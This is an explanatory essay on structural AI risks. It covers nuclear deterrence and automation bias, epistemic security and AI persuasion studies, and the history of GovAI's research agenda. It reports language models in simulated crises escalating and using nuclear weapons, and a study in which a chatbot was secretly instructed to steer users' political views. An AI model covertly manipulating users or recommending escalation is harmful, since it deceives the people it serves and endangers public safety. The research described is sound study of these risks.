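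Submarines are harder still to find. An attacker must detect one, identify it, locate it and track it until a weapon arrives, which can take hours or days. Small underwater drones have short-range sensors, limited batteries and slow communications, and the defender can jam, deceive or destroy them. To disarm a country, the attacker would have to succeed against its whole fleet at nearly the same time. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, likewise objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of America's missile submarines. Lieber and Press had noted that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment during parts of the Cold War, so no hiding place is inherently safe.

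The most likely exception is a small submarine fleet that has to pass through narrow waters. Boulanin and colleagues think that drones watching such passages could worry China, France, India or Britain. Horowitz and colleagues are less concerned because they say only Chinese and British submarines must use such passages to reach their main targets, and China also has land-based missiles. AI has improved greatly since 2019, which weakens the objections about sorting data, but better AI does much less to extend a drone's battery life or speed up the slow links that carry data under water.

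The structural risk remains despite the technical objections, because a state acts on what it believes about its weapons. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Basing the theory on belief makes it harder to refute, since proof that submarines are safe no longer counts against it, but its proponents must then show evidence of what governments fear. Some such evidence exists for Russia and China, whose military writers have discussed the threat at length. If belief is the problem, publishing sound analysis of what sensors cannot do might reduce the danger.

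### Speed and uncertainty

AI could also create pressure to escalate without threatening missile submarines. Horowitz and colleagues describe a conventional war in which autonomous weapons react faster than people can. A government that expects to lose within hours, or to lose track of the fighting, might threaten nuclear use early or hand authority to commanders in the field. Automating might gain one side time, but if both sides do it, both may have less time. But software that sorts sensor data quickly could show leaders that no attack is coming and give them longer to think.

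Uncertainty about what a machine is doing has similar effects. A remotely controlled drone looks much like an autonomous one, and a drone that carries sensors can look like one that carries a bomb. A participant in SIPRI's workshops imagined Russia detecting an unknown object near its naval base at Murmansk and putting its forces on alert, and the United States doing the same. In this scenario, the object turns out to be a survey drone that a non-nuclear US ally has lost control of. Boulanin and colleagues call this a remote possibility. They also describe a real incident in December 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone and returned it within about a week. The dispute would probably have been worse if the vessel had carried a crew.

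AI could also make nuclear rivalry safer. More reliable early warning would make a surprise attack harder, and a weaker state might use AI to protect its forces and restore the balance. Geist and Lohn added that the benefits of better intelligence depend on both sides having it, because a state that fell behind would feel more exposed. Partly for these reasons, neither Boulanin and colleagues at SIPRI nor Horowitz and colleagues claimed to know the net effect. The SIPRI team found it hard to imagine AI alone triggering nuclear use, and thought political tension and poor communication were at least as important as AI.

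### False alarms and automation bias

These structural channels differ from the more familiar risk that a machine will make a mistake. An example of such a mistake came in 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches with the highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and correctly reported a malfunction.

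Petrov had good reason to doubt the machine, because false alarms easily outnumber real attacks. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, and a system that never misses an attack gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, only about 1 percent of its alarms are real. If a second, equally good and independent system must confirm each alarm, the figure rises to about 99 percent. A Russian expert told SIPRI's workshops that nuclear powers with weapons on alert rely on such cross-checks. But two AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, so the second may add little.

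People can also fail to question a machine, a tendency known as automation bias. In the 2003 Iraq War, American Patriot air defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Crew members had the final say both times but, according to Horowitz and colleagues, trusted the system's wrong identification. During the Cold War, the KGB built a computer program, VRYAN, to tell Soviet leaders when they would need to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to feed it data that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's results then reinforced those fears. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) connects bias of this kind to the scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

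Horowitz and colleagues argue mainly that states accept more dangerous automation when they doubt that their weapons would survive an attack. The Soviet Union reportedly built Perimeter, a system that would pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the military leadership fell silent. Former Soviet officers said that it was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an uncertain warning. Chinese officials reportedly worry more about missing an attack than about a false alarm. If a faulty sensor caused an accidental launch, the fear that led the government to depend on that sensor would be a structural cause.

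### Human control and language models since 2020

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, and it did not rule out using AI to track another state's missiles. Some still argue for automation, and *Out of the Loop Again* sets out both sides. Supporters say automated systems could guarantee retaliation after an attack on a country's leaders, and that AI could make early warning more accurate. Critics expect false alarms and weaker strategic stability.

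RAND's workshops had discussed the possibility that an AI adviser on escalation would exist by 2040. Researchers can now test the idea with ordinary language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had five models play the governments of invented countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set three newer models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, and tactical nuclear weapons were used in nearly every game. No real cities were at stake in these simulations, and a different scenario or different instructions might change the models' choices. The experiments are better evidence of what such a model might advise than of what a leader would do with the advice.

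A wargame of this kind tests individual models and can expose a tendency to recommend escalation. Engineers can also count an early-warning model's false alarms on recorded data or try to fool it with altered images. But they have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, and good results in peacetime could encourage too much trust. To find automation bias, they would have to test the operators along with the software.

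Testing one model could give a misleading picture of structural risks. Software that finds every missile launcher in a set of satellite images would get a perfect score, but that accuracy might frighten a rival into striking first. The test would also miss the effect of speed, which depends on how both sides' forces interact, and the rival's beliefs, which are not a property of the model. To assess these dangers, an examiner would need to know who was using the software, where they had stationed their weapons, and what other governments could verify.

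## Epistemic security: how societies judge information and act on it

The outcome of a nuclear crisis can depend on what a few leaders believe about each other's weapons, but in a pandemic or a bank run, the beliefs of millions of people and their ability to act together matter. Epistemic security is a society's ability to protect the processes by which it produces, shares and judges information. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (Seger, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sets out the idea. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) worked on it with the Turing Institute and the British government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

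The definition is about processes, so a society can be epistemically secure and still be wrong for a while, as long as scientists, journalists and officials can find the error and the public has good reason to believe them when they do.

### The threat model

The researchers held workshops where professionals from several fields worked through six invented crises, and similar weaknesses kept appearing. Some people, whom Seger and colleagues call adversaries, interfere with information deliberately, such as a political campaign that fabricates a video of a rival. Others, whom they call blunderers, mislead people by accident or with good intentions. *The greatest security threat of the post-truth age* (The Star, 2022), by a co-author of the 2020 report, describes a hypothetical vaccine researcher who makes a slightly alarmist remark in an interview. Social media users spread the remark, and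 a widespread campaign against vaccination follows.

Adversaries and blunderers both benefit when attention is scarce. Long before the internet, in 1255, the Dominican friar Vincent of Beauvais lamented "the multitude of books, the shortness of time and the slipperiness of memory". There is now far more material, much of it hard to check, and the people who publish it compete for the same few hours of attention. Appeals to emotion often win, accurate or not. Closed communities also form easily online, and their members reject information that contradicts their beliefs.

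The last weakness is the loss of cues about whom to trust. Most people cannot check a medical claim themselves, so they use shortcuts, such as how many others believe it and whether the speaker sounds sincere. Seger's *Exploring epistemic security* describes how easily technology can exploit these shortcuts. Automated accounts can make a rare opinion look common, and a deepfake, a realistic video or recording made with AI, can make a trusted person appear to say something they never said. Deepfakes also make genuine evidence easier to dismiss. Seger notes that people have used claims of faked videos to justify a coup in Gabon and to clear a Malaysian cabinet minister.

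### A pandemic scenario

One of the six invented crises was a global health emergency. Participants mapped the groups trying to contain it, the adversaries working against them and the public that both sides influenced, then marked where someone could intervene. CSER's *Tackling misinformation during crisis* explains the concern: people are less likely to act together if they disagree about what the crisis is or whether the proposed response works.

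In such an emergency, the weaknesses could combine like this. Health officials publish an accurate but dull notice about a vaccine's safety. The researcher's careless remark travels further because it is alarming. Members of a closed community read the official correction as proof of a cover-up, and automated accounts make that community look large. Undecided people, who judge a view partly by how many others seem to hold it, put off their vaccination. The disease spreads before officials regain their trust.

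A little more hesitation about a vaccine can turn a shrinking epidemic into a growing one. To take invented numbers, suppose that each infected person infects four others when nobody is immune, and that the vaccine blocks infection completely. If 80 percent of people take it, each case leads to 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 new cases, and 1,000 cases shrink to about 107 after ten rounds of infection. If only 70 percent take it, each case leads to 1.2 new cases, and the 1,000 grow to about 6,200.

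### When nobody is at fault

The adversaries in this story are guilty of misuse, but much of the problem would remain without them. It is lawful for a researcher to voice a doubt and for a newspaper to report it, and an algorithm that recommends whatever people are likely to click on is working as its makers intended. One actor's restraint would not help much, because a newspaper that drops an alarming headline may lose readers to one that keeps it. The shared cause is competition for attention, which makes this part of the problem structural.

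Seger gives a small example from London in 2017. Two men shouted at each other on an Underground platform at Oxford Circus while the official terrorist threat level was "severe" and the area was full of Christmas shoppers. False reports of gunshots spread on Twitter and the crowd stampeded, though nobody had intended to cause a panic.

*Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes a larger, hypothetical case. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security asked 30 experts to work through new scenarios, including a British bank run. In that scenario, hostile states spread exaggerated but plausible reports about the banks. Small but real thefts from accounts come to light, and people take them as evidence of a cover-up. Customers rush to move their money, which overloads the banking apps, and people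 see the failing apps as further proof of collapse. Even a customer who believes the bank is sound then has reason to withdraw before everyone else does. Part of this happened in 2019, when false rumours on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent. The rumours were credible partly because the bank's share price really had fallen.

Most such cases have mixed causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists weakened epistemic security among the "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", but notes that the example also involves some malicious intent. Weakened epistemic security can also be a risk factor for other dangers. Dafoe argued in 2020 that if advanced democracies became worse at deliberating, they would be less likely to manage advanced AI competently.

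Workshop scenarios can show how a crisis might unfold, but not how likely it is. In *Exploring epistemic security*, Seger grants that in some respects the world has never been more epistemically secure, because people can produce and share good information so easily. Her 2023 paper *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk) argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising, rather than that things are already dire.

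### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is easier to measure than shared knowledge. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

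The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another 19 persuaders were professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

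| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers held it to the debaters' speed and message length. Normally it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation.

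In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by 7 pence.

The most troubling result for epistemic security is that false claims were about as strongly associated with changes of opinion as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. These participants had lost the cues that the 2020 threat model describes, at least in a fast text conversation with a stranger.

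When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, however, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The participants were also paid volunteers, and their conversations about policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Few people may want to talk to a chatbot about policy for that long outside a study.

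### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) emphasise in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* that people have to receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded. An experiment that assigns people to a persuasive conversation guarantees that they receive the message. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) did not guarantee this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

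They built a chatbot much like the commercial ones and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject arose naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

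Velez and colleagues expected almost everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to all three versions. Even then, 40 percent of the covert group never saw it mentioned.

The covert campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Expressed as votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. The margin of error for the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so that estimate by itself is compatible with no effect.

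Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those it reached, still a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to go on using it.

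These results are reassuring about a company that secretly changes its chatbot's instructions. But a more determined company might train the model to be persuasive, which the experiment did not test. On the other hand, Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they expect smaller effects in a prominent election.

### Persuasion and shared knowledge

Both experiments measured how far a conversation moves people towards a chosen position, not whether it weakens what a society knows. Persuasion can improve shared knowledge, as when a chatbot wins over doubters with accurate evidence. If voters learn to dismiss any inconvenient video as a fake, genuine recordings lose their value as evidence, even though nobody has persuaded those voters of a policy.

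A randomised experiment could easily miss that second change, because it compares people who live in the same society. If AI-generated posts make everyone more suspicious, suspicion rises equally in the treatment and control groups, and the experiment finds no difference. The 1-point result is also not a 1-point swing in national opinion, because the chatbot argued against each user's own view and so would have moved supporters and opponents of basic income in opposite directions.

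Still, small individual effects can matter to a society near a threshold. In the vaccine example, a fall in uptake of one percentage point from 75.5 percent would set the epidemic growing, while the same fall from 80 percent would leave it shrinking.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) separates threats to one person's reasoning from threats to collective knowledge, which arise when many people hand their reasoning to language models. Individual accuracy can improve while collective accuracy declines. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question, and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, independently of the others. The majority is right about 98 percent of the time, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Now suppose they all follow the advice of the same AI, which is right 70 percent of the time. Each voter is more accurate than before, but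 the majority is now right only 70 percent of the time.

This harm would be structural by the 2019 test, because a voter who went back to independent judgement would be wrong more often and would barely help the group. Nobody has lied, and the adviser is more accurate than any of the people it advises. However, real people's errors are never fully independent, and an adviser that was right 99 percent of the time would be more accurate than even the independent crowd. The size of the danger therefore depends on how accurate the models are and how many people rely on the same one.

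### Deepfakes and manipulation in policy

Seger and colleagues warned in 2020 against treating epistemic threats as a "laundry list" with a narrow fix for each, since fixing one could make another worse. They recommended mapping whole information systems, training specialists who could advise governments in a crisis, and making reliable information more prominent.

Rules for AI have since taken up narrower parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires disclosure of deepfakes, and the code of practice for general-purpose models covers "harmful manipulation" as a risk for developers to assess. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, although it also has a chapter on human autonomy. A narrower focus is practical because legislators can see who should bear the duty, since a deepfake has a maker and a developer can test a model before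 releasing it. Researchers still study the wider problem. *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026), whose 30 authors include Seger and Hackenburg, is concerned with humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs.

The 2026 scenarios suggest what the narrower rules leave out. Seger lists seven priorities for governments, of which two are tools for verifying where content came from and the management of AI risks. The other five are local news, media literacy, cybersecurity, crisis protocols for online platforms, and emergency planning that takes account of false information. Labelling deepfakes would have done little about the Metro Bank rumours, which drew on a real fall in the share price. Nor would it have made up for the lack of timely official information after the 2024 attack in Southport, when false stories about the attacker's identity spread and riots followed.

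Testing a model's ability to manipulate people has a similar limit. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when it had to write at human speed, so its persuasiveness depended partly on the product's settings. The models Velez and colleagues used were highly persuasive in a separate test but seldom had the chance to argue in ordinary use. Velez and colleagues propose that outsiders regularly audit chatbots' answers, which could expose a company that had secretly begun to steer its users. To assess dependence on a single honest adviser, auditors would also need to know how many people relied on it and what other sources they still consulted.

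## How GovAI's research moved towards frontier models

Nuclear stability and public deliberation were two topics in a much wider research programme. In the 2018 agenda, Dafoe divided AI governance into three clusters and compared them to parts of building a city. Research on the technical landscape covers what AI can do and how fast it is improving, which is like learning the price and strength of steel. AI politics covers what companies, governments and the public want and how they might harm one another, as a city's developers, residents and businesses might. Ideal governance is the equivalent of drawing up the city's master plan.

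The topics included inequality, surveillance, job losses, trade policy and arms races. Domestic regulation shared a subheading with public opinion. Dafoe declined to rank the topics, but advised researchers to choose questions that were important, tractable, neglected and suited to their skills. In slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) posted the following year, he added a fourth cluster, policy, for turning long-term goals into near-term action.

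The leading AI companies were part of this programme from the start, however. Dafoe opened the agenda with a scenario in which one laboratory concludes that a big push could give it superhuman capabilities in strategic fields within 6 to 24 months. He wanted researchers to know what to advise that laboratory and what to tell governments and the public.

### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In September 2020 Dafoe published an essay, *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact*, which explained why the programme had to be so broad. It compares three ways of imagining advanced AI:

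- The superintelligence perspective pictures an AI agent far more capable than any human. The main danger is that people lose control of it, especially if it improves very quickly.
- The AI ecology perspective pictures a great variety of systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations. Dafoe's example is Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which machines displace humans from the economy without any single moment of takeover.
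- The general-purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power or electricity. Even fairly ordinary AI could change wages, the cost of surveillance, the structure of markets and the balance of military power.

Dafoe thought that the second and especially the third of these revealed structural risks. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person or group for them.

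The choice of perspective also affects where research money should go. Dafoe argued that someone who expects superintelligence soon should concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups likely to build it. Someone who expects an ecology of systems or a general-purpose technology may think the total risk is just as high, but spread over many more scenarios. Studying those scenarios requires economists, political scientists and experts on war as well as computer scientists.

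The essay describes several ways AI could lead to catastrophe that the superintelligence perspective tends to miss. AI could shift power between countries, and a declining country may prefer to fight early because its rising rival cannot credibly promise restraint later. Winner-take-all markets, the replacement of workers and cheap surveillance could make societies more unequal and repressive and, at the extreme, lead to lasting global totalitarianism. Social media had arguably already weakened public deliberation, and Dafoe feared that mass manipulation through psychological profiling, which was not yet possible, would weaken it further. He gave no probabilities for these outcomes, and argued for studying them because it was uncertain which would matter most.

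### Value erosion

The last pathway is value erosion, which Dafoe had already listed among his four sources of catastrophe in 2018. He argued that the pressure to cut corners on safety in an AI race also applies to anything else people care about, if protecting it makes them less competitive. His possible present-day examples were privacy, relative equality and markets without monopolies. Over time, the countries, companies or autonomous AIs that prosper might be those that have given up the most of what people care about.

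A value can disappear in this way without anyone changing their mind. Suppose companies that protect their customers' privacy start with 90 percent of a market and grow by 5 percent a year, while companies that exploit personal data start with 10 percent and grow by 10 percent a year. After 47 years the two groups are about equal in size. After 100 years the companies that protect privacy have 8 percent of the market, even though none of them has lowered its standards.

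Value erosion is structural by the 2019 test because a single company cannot stop it by being more scrupulous. A rule that binds every company could stop it by closing the gap in growth. In a later chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe agreed that global institutions could in principle govern such competition, but he expected uncertainty, bargaining problems and above all great-power rivalry to get in the way.

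The argument depends on a lasting trade-off between the value and competitive success. If customers will pay for privacy, or if careless companies suffer expensive scandals, the gap in growth may close or reverse without any new institution. Judging whether value erosion is a serious danger therefore requires examining each value separately, which neither the essay nor the chapter does.

### The case for a broad portfolio

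Dafoe concluded that the field needed "a broad and diverse portfolio", and he wanted it to be closely connected to computer science, social science and policymaking. He also rejected what he called the product model of research, which values a project mainly for its written answers. He estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research came from other things, such as trained people, credibility and access to decision-makers.

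Dafoe's main example was the attempt to put nuclear weapons under international control in 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped others see the danger of an arms race. But the negotiations depended on espionage, technical details and the personalities of a few officials, which nobody could have planned for decades ahead. Dafoe thought a detailed plan for the international control of AI would almost certainly fail too, though the people who tried to write one would be better prepared.

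### What GovAI published

Lists of papers are the most consistent public record of what GovAI's researchers worked on, though they miss most of what a research centre contributes if Dafoe's estimate is right. GovAI's annual report for 2020 again argues for a diverse portfolio and lists 17 academic papers and major reports. The later lists come from GovAI's review of 2021, *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* (2024), *Annual Report 2024* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

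The table counts each paper once per list, under its main subject, judged by its title and by GovAI's summary where there is one. It leaves out blog posts, opinion articles, submissions to governments and the separate lists of work by outside affiliates. The subjects are:

- Advanced models and their developers: the safety, misuse, testing, release or regulation of general-purpose models, and the conduct of the companies that build AI.
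- Computing hardware: chips, data centres and cloud providers.
- Economy: work, growth, competition and the distribution of AI's benefits.
- International politics: war, rivalry, China's role and international institutions.
- Agents and cooperation: AI agents, and how AI systems deal with people and with each other.
- Everything else: for example, public opinion, research ethics, privacy technology and laws on AI in general.

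| Main subject | 2020 | 2021 | January 2023 to March 2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced models and their developers | 1 | 1 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Computing hardware | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Economy | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| International politics | 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Agents and cooperation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Everything else | 8 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 37 | 29 | 28 |

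Papers on advanced models, their developers and computing hardware made up 6 percent of the 2020 list and 4 percent of the 2021 list, but 59, 62 and 57 percent of the three later lists. The share on the economy and international politics fell from 41 and 50 percent to 22, 14 and 11 percent. The number of papers on the economy and international politics also fell, from twelve in 2021 to three in 2025, so the organisation's growth does not fully explain their smaller share.

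The titles show the same change. In 2020 GovAI published a proposal for a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would commit in advance to share their profits if they captured an extremely large part of the world economy. Another paper was about which assets deserve attention from the highest levels of the state, and was partly meant to steer governments away from needless rivalry. A third used historical cases to examine how national security might influence antitrust decisions about AI companies. All three are about the setting in which companies and states compete.

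In its 2023 report, GovAI highlighted three papers: the white paper on regulating frontier models, an assessment of the dangers and benefits of publishing the weights of highly capable models, and a survey of experts on 50 possible safety practices for AI companies. It also described its work on computing power, including a proposal that cloud providers check the identity of their customers, as banks do.

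Some of the sorting is debatable. For 2020, "everything else" includes a chapter on policy for superintelligent AI, a paper on whether publishing AI research helps criminals and a paper on the effects of more data-efficient AI. Moving these three and three similar cases from 2021 into the first group would raise the figures for those years to 24 and 17 percent, still far below the shares from 2023 onwards. Three papers appear in the lists for both 2020 and 2021, and seven, counting later versions, appear in the lists for both 2023 and 2024. The table has no column for 2022, so it cannot show when the change began.

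A greater difficulty with the counts is that a paper's subject doesn't show whether it takes a structural perspective. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, one of the 2025 papers in the first group, examines company policies that allow a developer to weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model. If every company has such a policy, one careless release can lower the standard for all of them, which is a structural risk as the term was used in 2019. *Coordinated Pausing*, from 2023, is also about developers acting together. Conversely, a paper on the economy need not be about risk. The counts are therefore good evidence that GovAI changed its subjects, but weaker evidence that its researchers stopped thinking about structure.

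### The departure from Oxford and the policy team

GovAI became an independent nonprofit between the 2020 and 2023 lists. It did so because Google's DeepMind had offered Dafoe a senior position in 2021, and Oxford University said that he could not hold both jobs and that GovAI's status as an Oxford research centre depended on his post. In its announcement, GovAI added that many of its members already worked elsewhere and that a nonprofit would have less administration.

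Dafoe became GovAI's president, and Ben Garfinkel, who had been there for five years, became acting director. Garfinkel's review of 2021 reported $3.8 million in new funds and more freedom in hiring. The plans for the coming year included helping to "bridge the gap between AI governance research and policy".

A reader of the announcement asked whether an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies impartially. A GovAI staff member replied that it would continue to work on regulation, that people with a clear conflict of interest would step aside from related decisions, and that no single sector would hold a majority on the board. Dafoe left the board in 2024, when GovAI set up a formal board of directors.

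On 1 August 2022, Anderljung (2022) wrote in *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI laboratories should do "in the next few years". GovAI chose three subjects to start with. On computing power, the team would ask whether governments could use access to chips to monitor or restrict dangerous AI. On corporate governance, it would study how a laboratory's board should oversee its managers. On regulation, its example questions included whether foundation models (another name for general-purpose models) should be "a regulatory target".

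The team at first consisted of Markus Anderljung, its leader; Jonas Schuett, who specialised in corporate governance; and Lennart Heim, who specialised in computing power. Their methods included working backwards from a desirable outcome, such as an effective treaty, to a recommendation that a government could adopt now.

### Explanations for the change

GovAI itself explains the shift mainly by demand from governments. In the 2023 report, Garfinkel wrote that policymakers had "quite abruptly" woken up to the possibility that AI could transform the world. Institutions felt pressure to act but had few experts and few concrete proposals. GovAI wrote memos for the British government and lent it staff, and its papers on open models and cloud providers addressed questions that officials were already asking.

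That surge followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, four months after Anderljung announced the policy team. It can help explain why GovAI published so much on frontier models in 2023, but GovAI had already chosen the subject by then. Demand had been growing more quietly before the surge. While GovAI was leaving Oxford, the staff member who answered the question about conflicts of interest said that concrete policy advice had increased over the previous one or two years because the field was maturing, policymakers increasingly wanted to regulate AI, and some GovAI researchers were interested in such work.

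Tractability was one of the criteria in the 2018 agenda, and computing power meets it unusually well. The 2024 report describes computing power as easy to detect, count and withhold, and notes that only a few companies make the most important components. A regulator can act on such facts more easily than on the long-run balance of power between countries. In the podcast interview *Markus Anderljung on the AI Policy Landscape*, Anderljung advised people who want to influence AI laboratories to look for problems that the companies already have or will soon feel. These statements explain why GovAI found work on models and chips attractive, but they do not show that anyone there judged inequality or war too intractable to study.

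The changes between the lists closely match changes in staff. Dafoe or Jeffrey Ding, a specialist in China and technology, wrote or co-wrote all eight of the 2021 papers on international politics. The economist Anton Korinek wrote or co-wrote all four of the papers on the economy in 2021, and all four in the 2023 list. Anderljung, Schuett or Heim wrote or co-wrote at least 18 of the 22 papers on advanced models and hardware in the 2023 list. So a handful of people can account for most of the rise and fall in the table. But staffing is not a full explanation, because GovAI had created the policy team to fill a gap it had identified.

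Funding is easier to link to how much research GovAI did than to what it studied. According to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* page, GovAI had received nearly $3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy by July 2022, far more than from any other donor listed there. Its spending then rose from $3.9 million in 2023 to $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy had already supported GovAI in 2020, when GovAI's research covered a much wider range of topics, so gaining this donor cannot explain the move towards frontier models. A donor's priorities could have shifted over the same years, but GovAI's reports do not mention any request to work on frontier models.

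Expecting advanced AI sooner would also have justified the change. Dafoe's 2020 essay implies that anyone who came to expect superintelligence soon should move towards the laboratories and their models. The early documents do not record such a change of belief. In 2018 Dafoe cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave about a 10 percent chance of AI surpassing humans at all tasks within a decade, and 25 percent within two. The handbook chapter cites a later survey with slightly lower figures for broadly human-level AI, 8 and 22 percent. These are the opinions of machine learning researchers, which GovAI's staff may not have shared. The 2022 announcement refers to the next few years because governments could prepare in that time, and it gives no date for advanced AI.

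The clearest evidence of surprise at the speed of AI progress dates from after GovAI's research had moved towards frontier models. In 2025 GovAI researchers helped to survey experts on biological risk and found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030.

The timing therefore suggests a sequence of causes rather than a single one. GovAI's researchers had begun giving more concrete policy advice by 2021. In 2022 GovAI assembled a team to work on models, companies and chips, and in 2023 governments suddenly wanted that team's expertise. Dafoe's published views did not narrow in the same way. In the handbook chapter, he still calls for a field with an "expansive ambitious scope" and lists value erosion among four clusters of extreme risk.

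### Labour, agents and resilience since 2023

GovAI kept up its wider interests in 2023, the busiest year for frontier models. It hired Sam Manning, its first staff researcher on the automation of work, a subject it expected to become "increasingly important in the coming years". GovAI said the appointment was a way to broaden its expertise and stay ahead of changing priorities. Korinek gave evidence to the US Senate on AI and the labour market.

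*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a 2024 paper by GovAI researchers, argues that controlling which models exist becomes less feasible as more developers learn to build them, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. It proposes that societies also learn to avoid, defend against and remedy the harm. For example, a society facing AI-assisted election interference would strengthen the election as well as restrict the model. GovAI nevertheless described its core research areas that year as computing power, risk management at frontier companies and frontier regulation.

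By its own account, GovAI covered a wider range of topics in 2025 than before. Its research team grew from 11 to 17 people, and it set up two new teams on frontier AI. The risk management team studies how companies write and keep to their safety policies, and the threat modelling team estimates how much harm a given capability could do. In one of the threat modelling team's reports, Luca Righetti considered an AI system that enabled a further 10 percent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helped them plan an attack. The annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1 percent, which would mean about 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Righetti stressed that all such forecasts were highly uncertain. The calculation belongs to the study of misuse because it estimates how a model's capabilities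 could help one person commit a crime.

The economists studied how AI affects productivity. Manning and colleagues estimated that language models could directly speed up 17 percent of the tasks in an average American company, and 47 percent if companies partly built them into their other software. In a randomised trial, AI tools raised productivity by between 34 and 140 percent on most of the legal tasks tested. Any forecast of job losses or of workers' bargaining power needs figures like these, though neither result is itself an estimate of risk. The table understates this work because it leaves out short pieces. Manning wrote or co-wrote five of the eight that GovAI listed for 2025, on subjects such as job losses, trade and sharing the wealth that AI creates.

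Research on AI agents grew most, from two papers in 2024 to seven in 2025, and some of it takes a structural approach. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that even when an agent is well trained, strangers who deal with it cannot be sure that a human will be held accountable for what it does. The paper proposes shared systems outside the agents, similar to the internet's common security protocols, that could for instance tie each agent to an identifiable user. No developer could provide this on its own by improving its model. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* deals with dangers that involve many AI systems at once.

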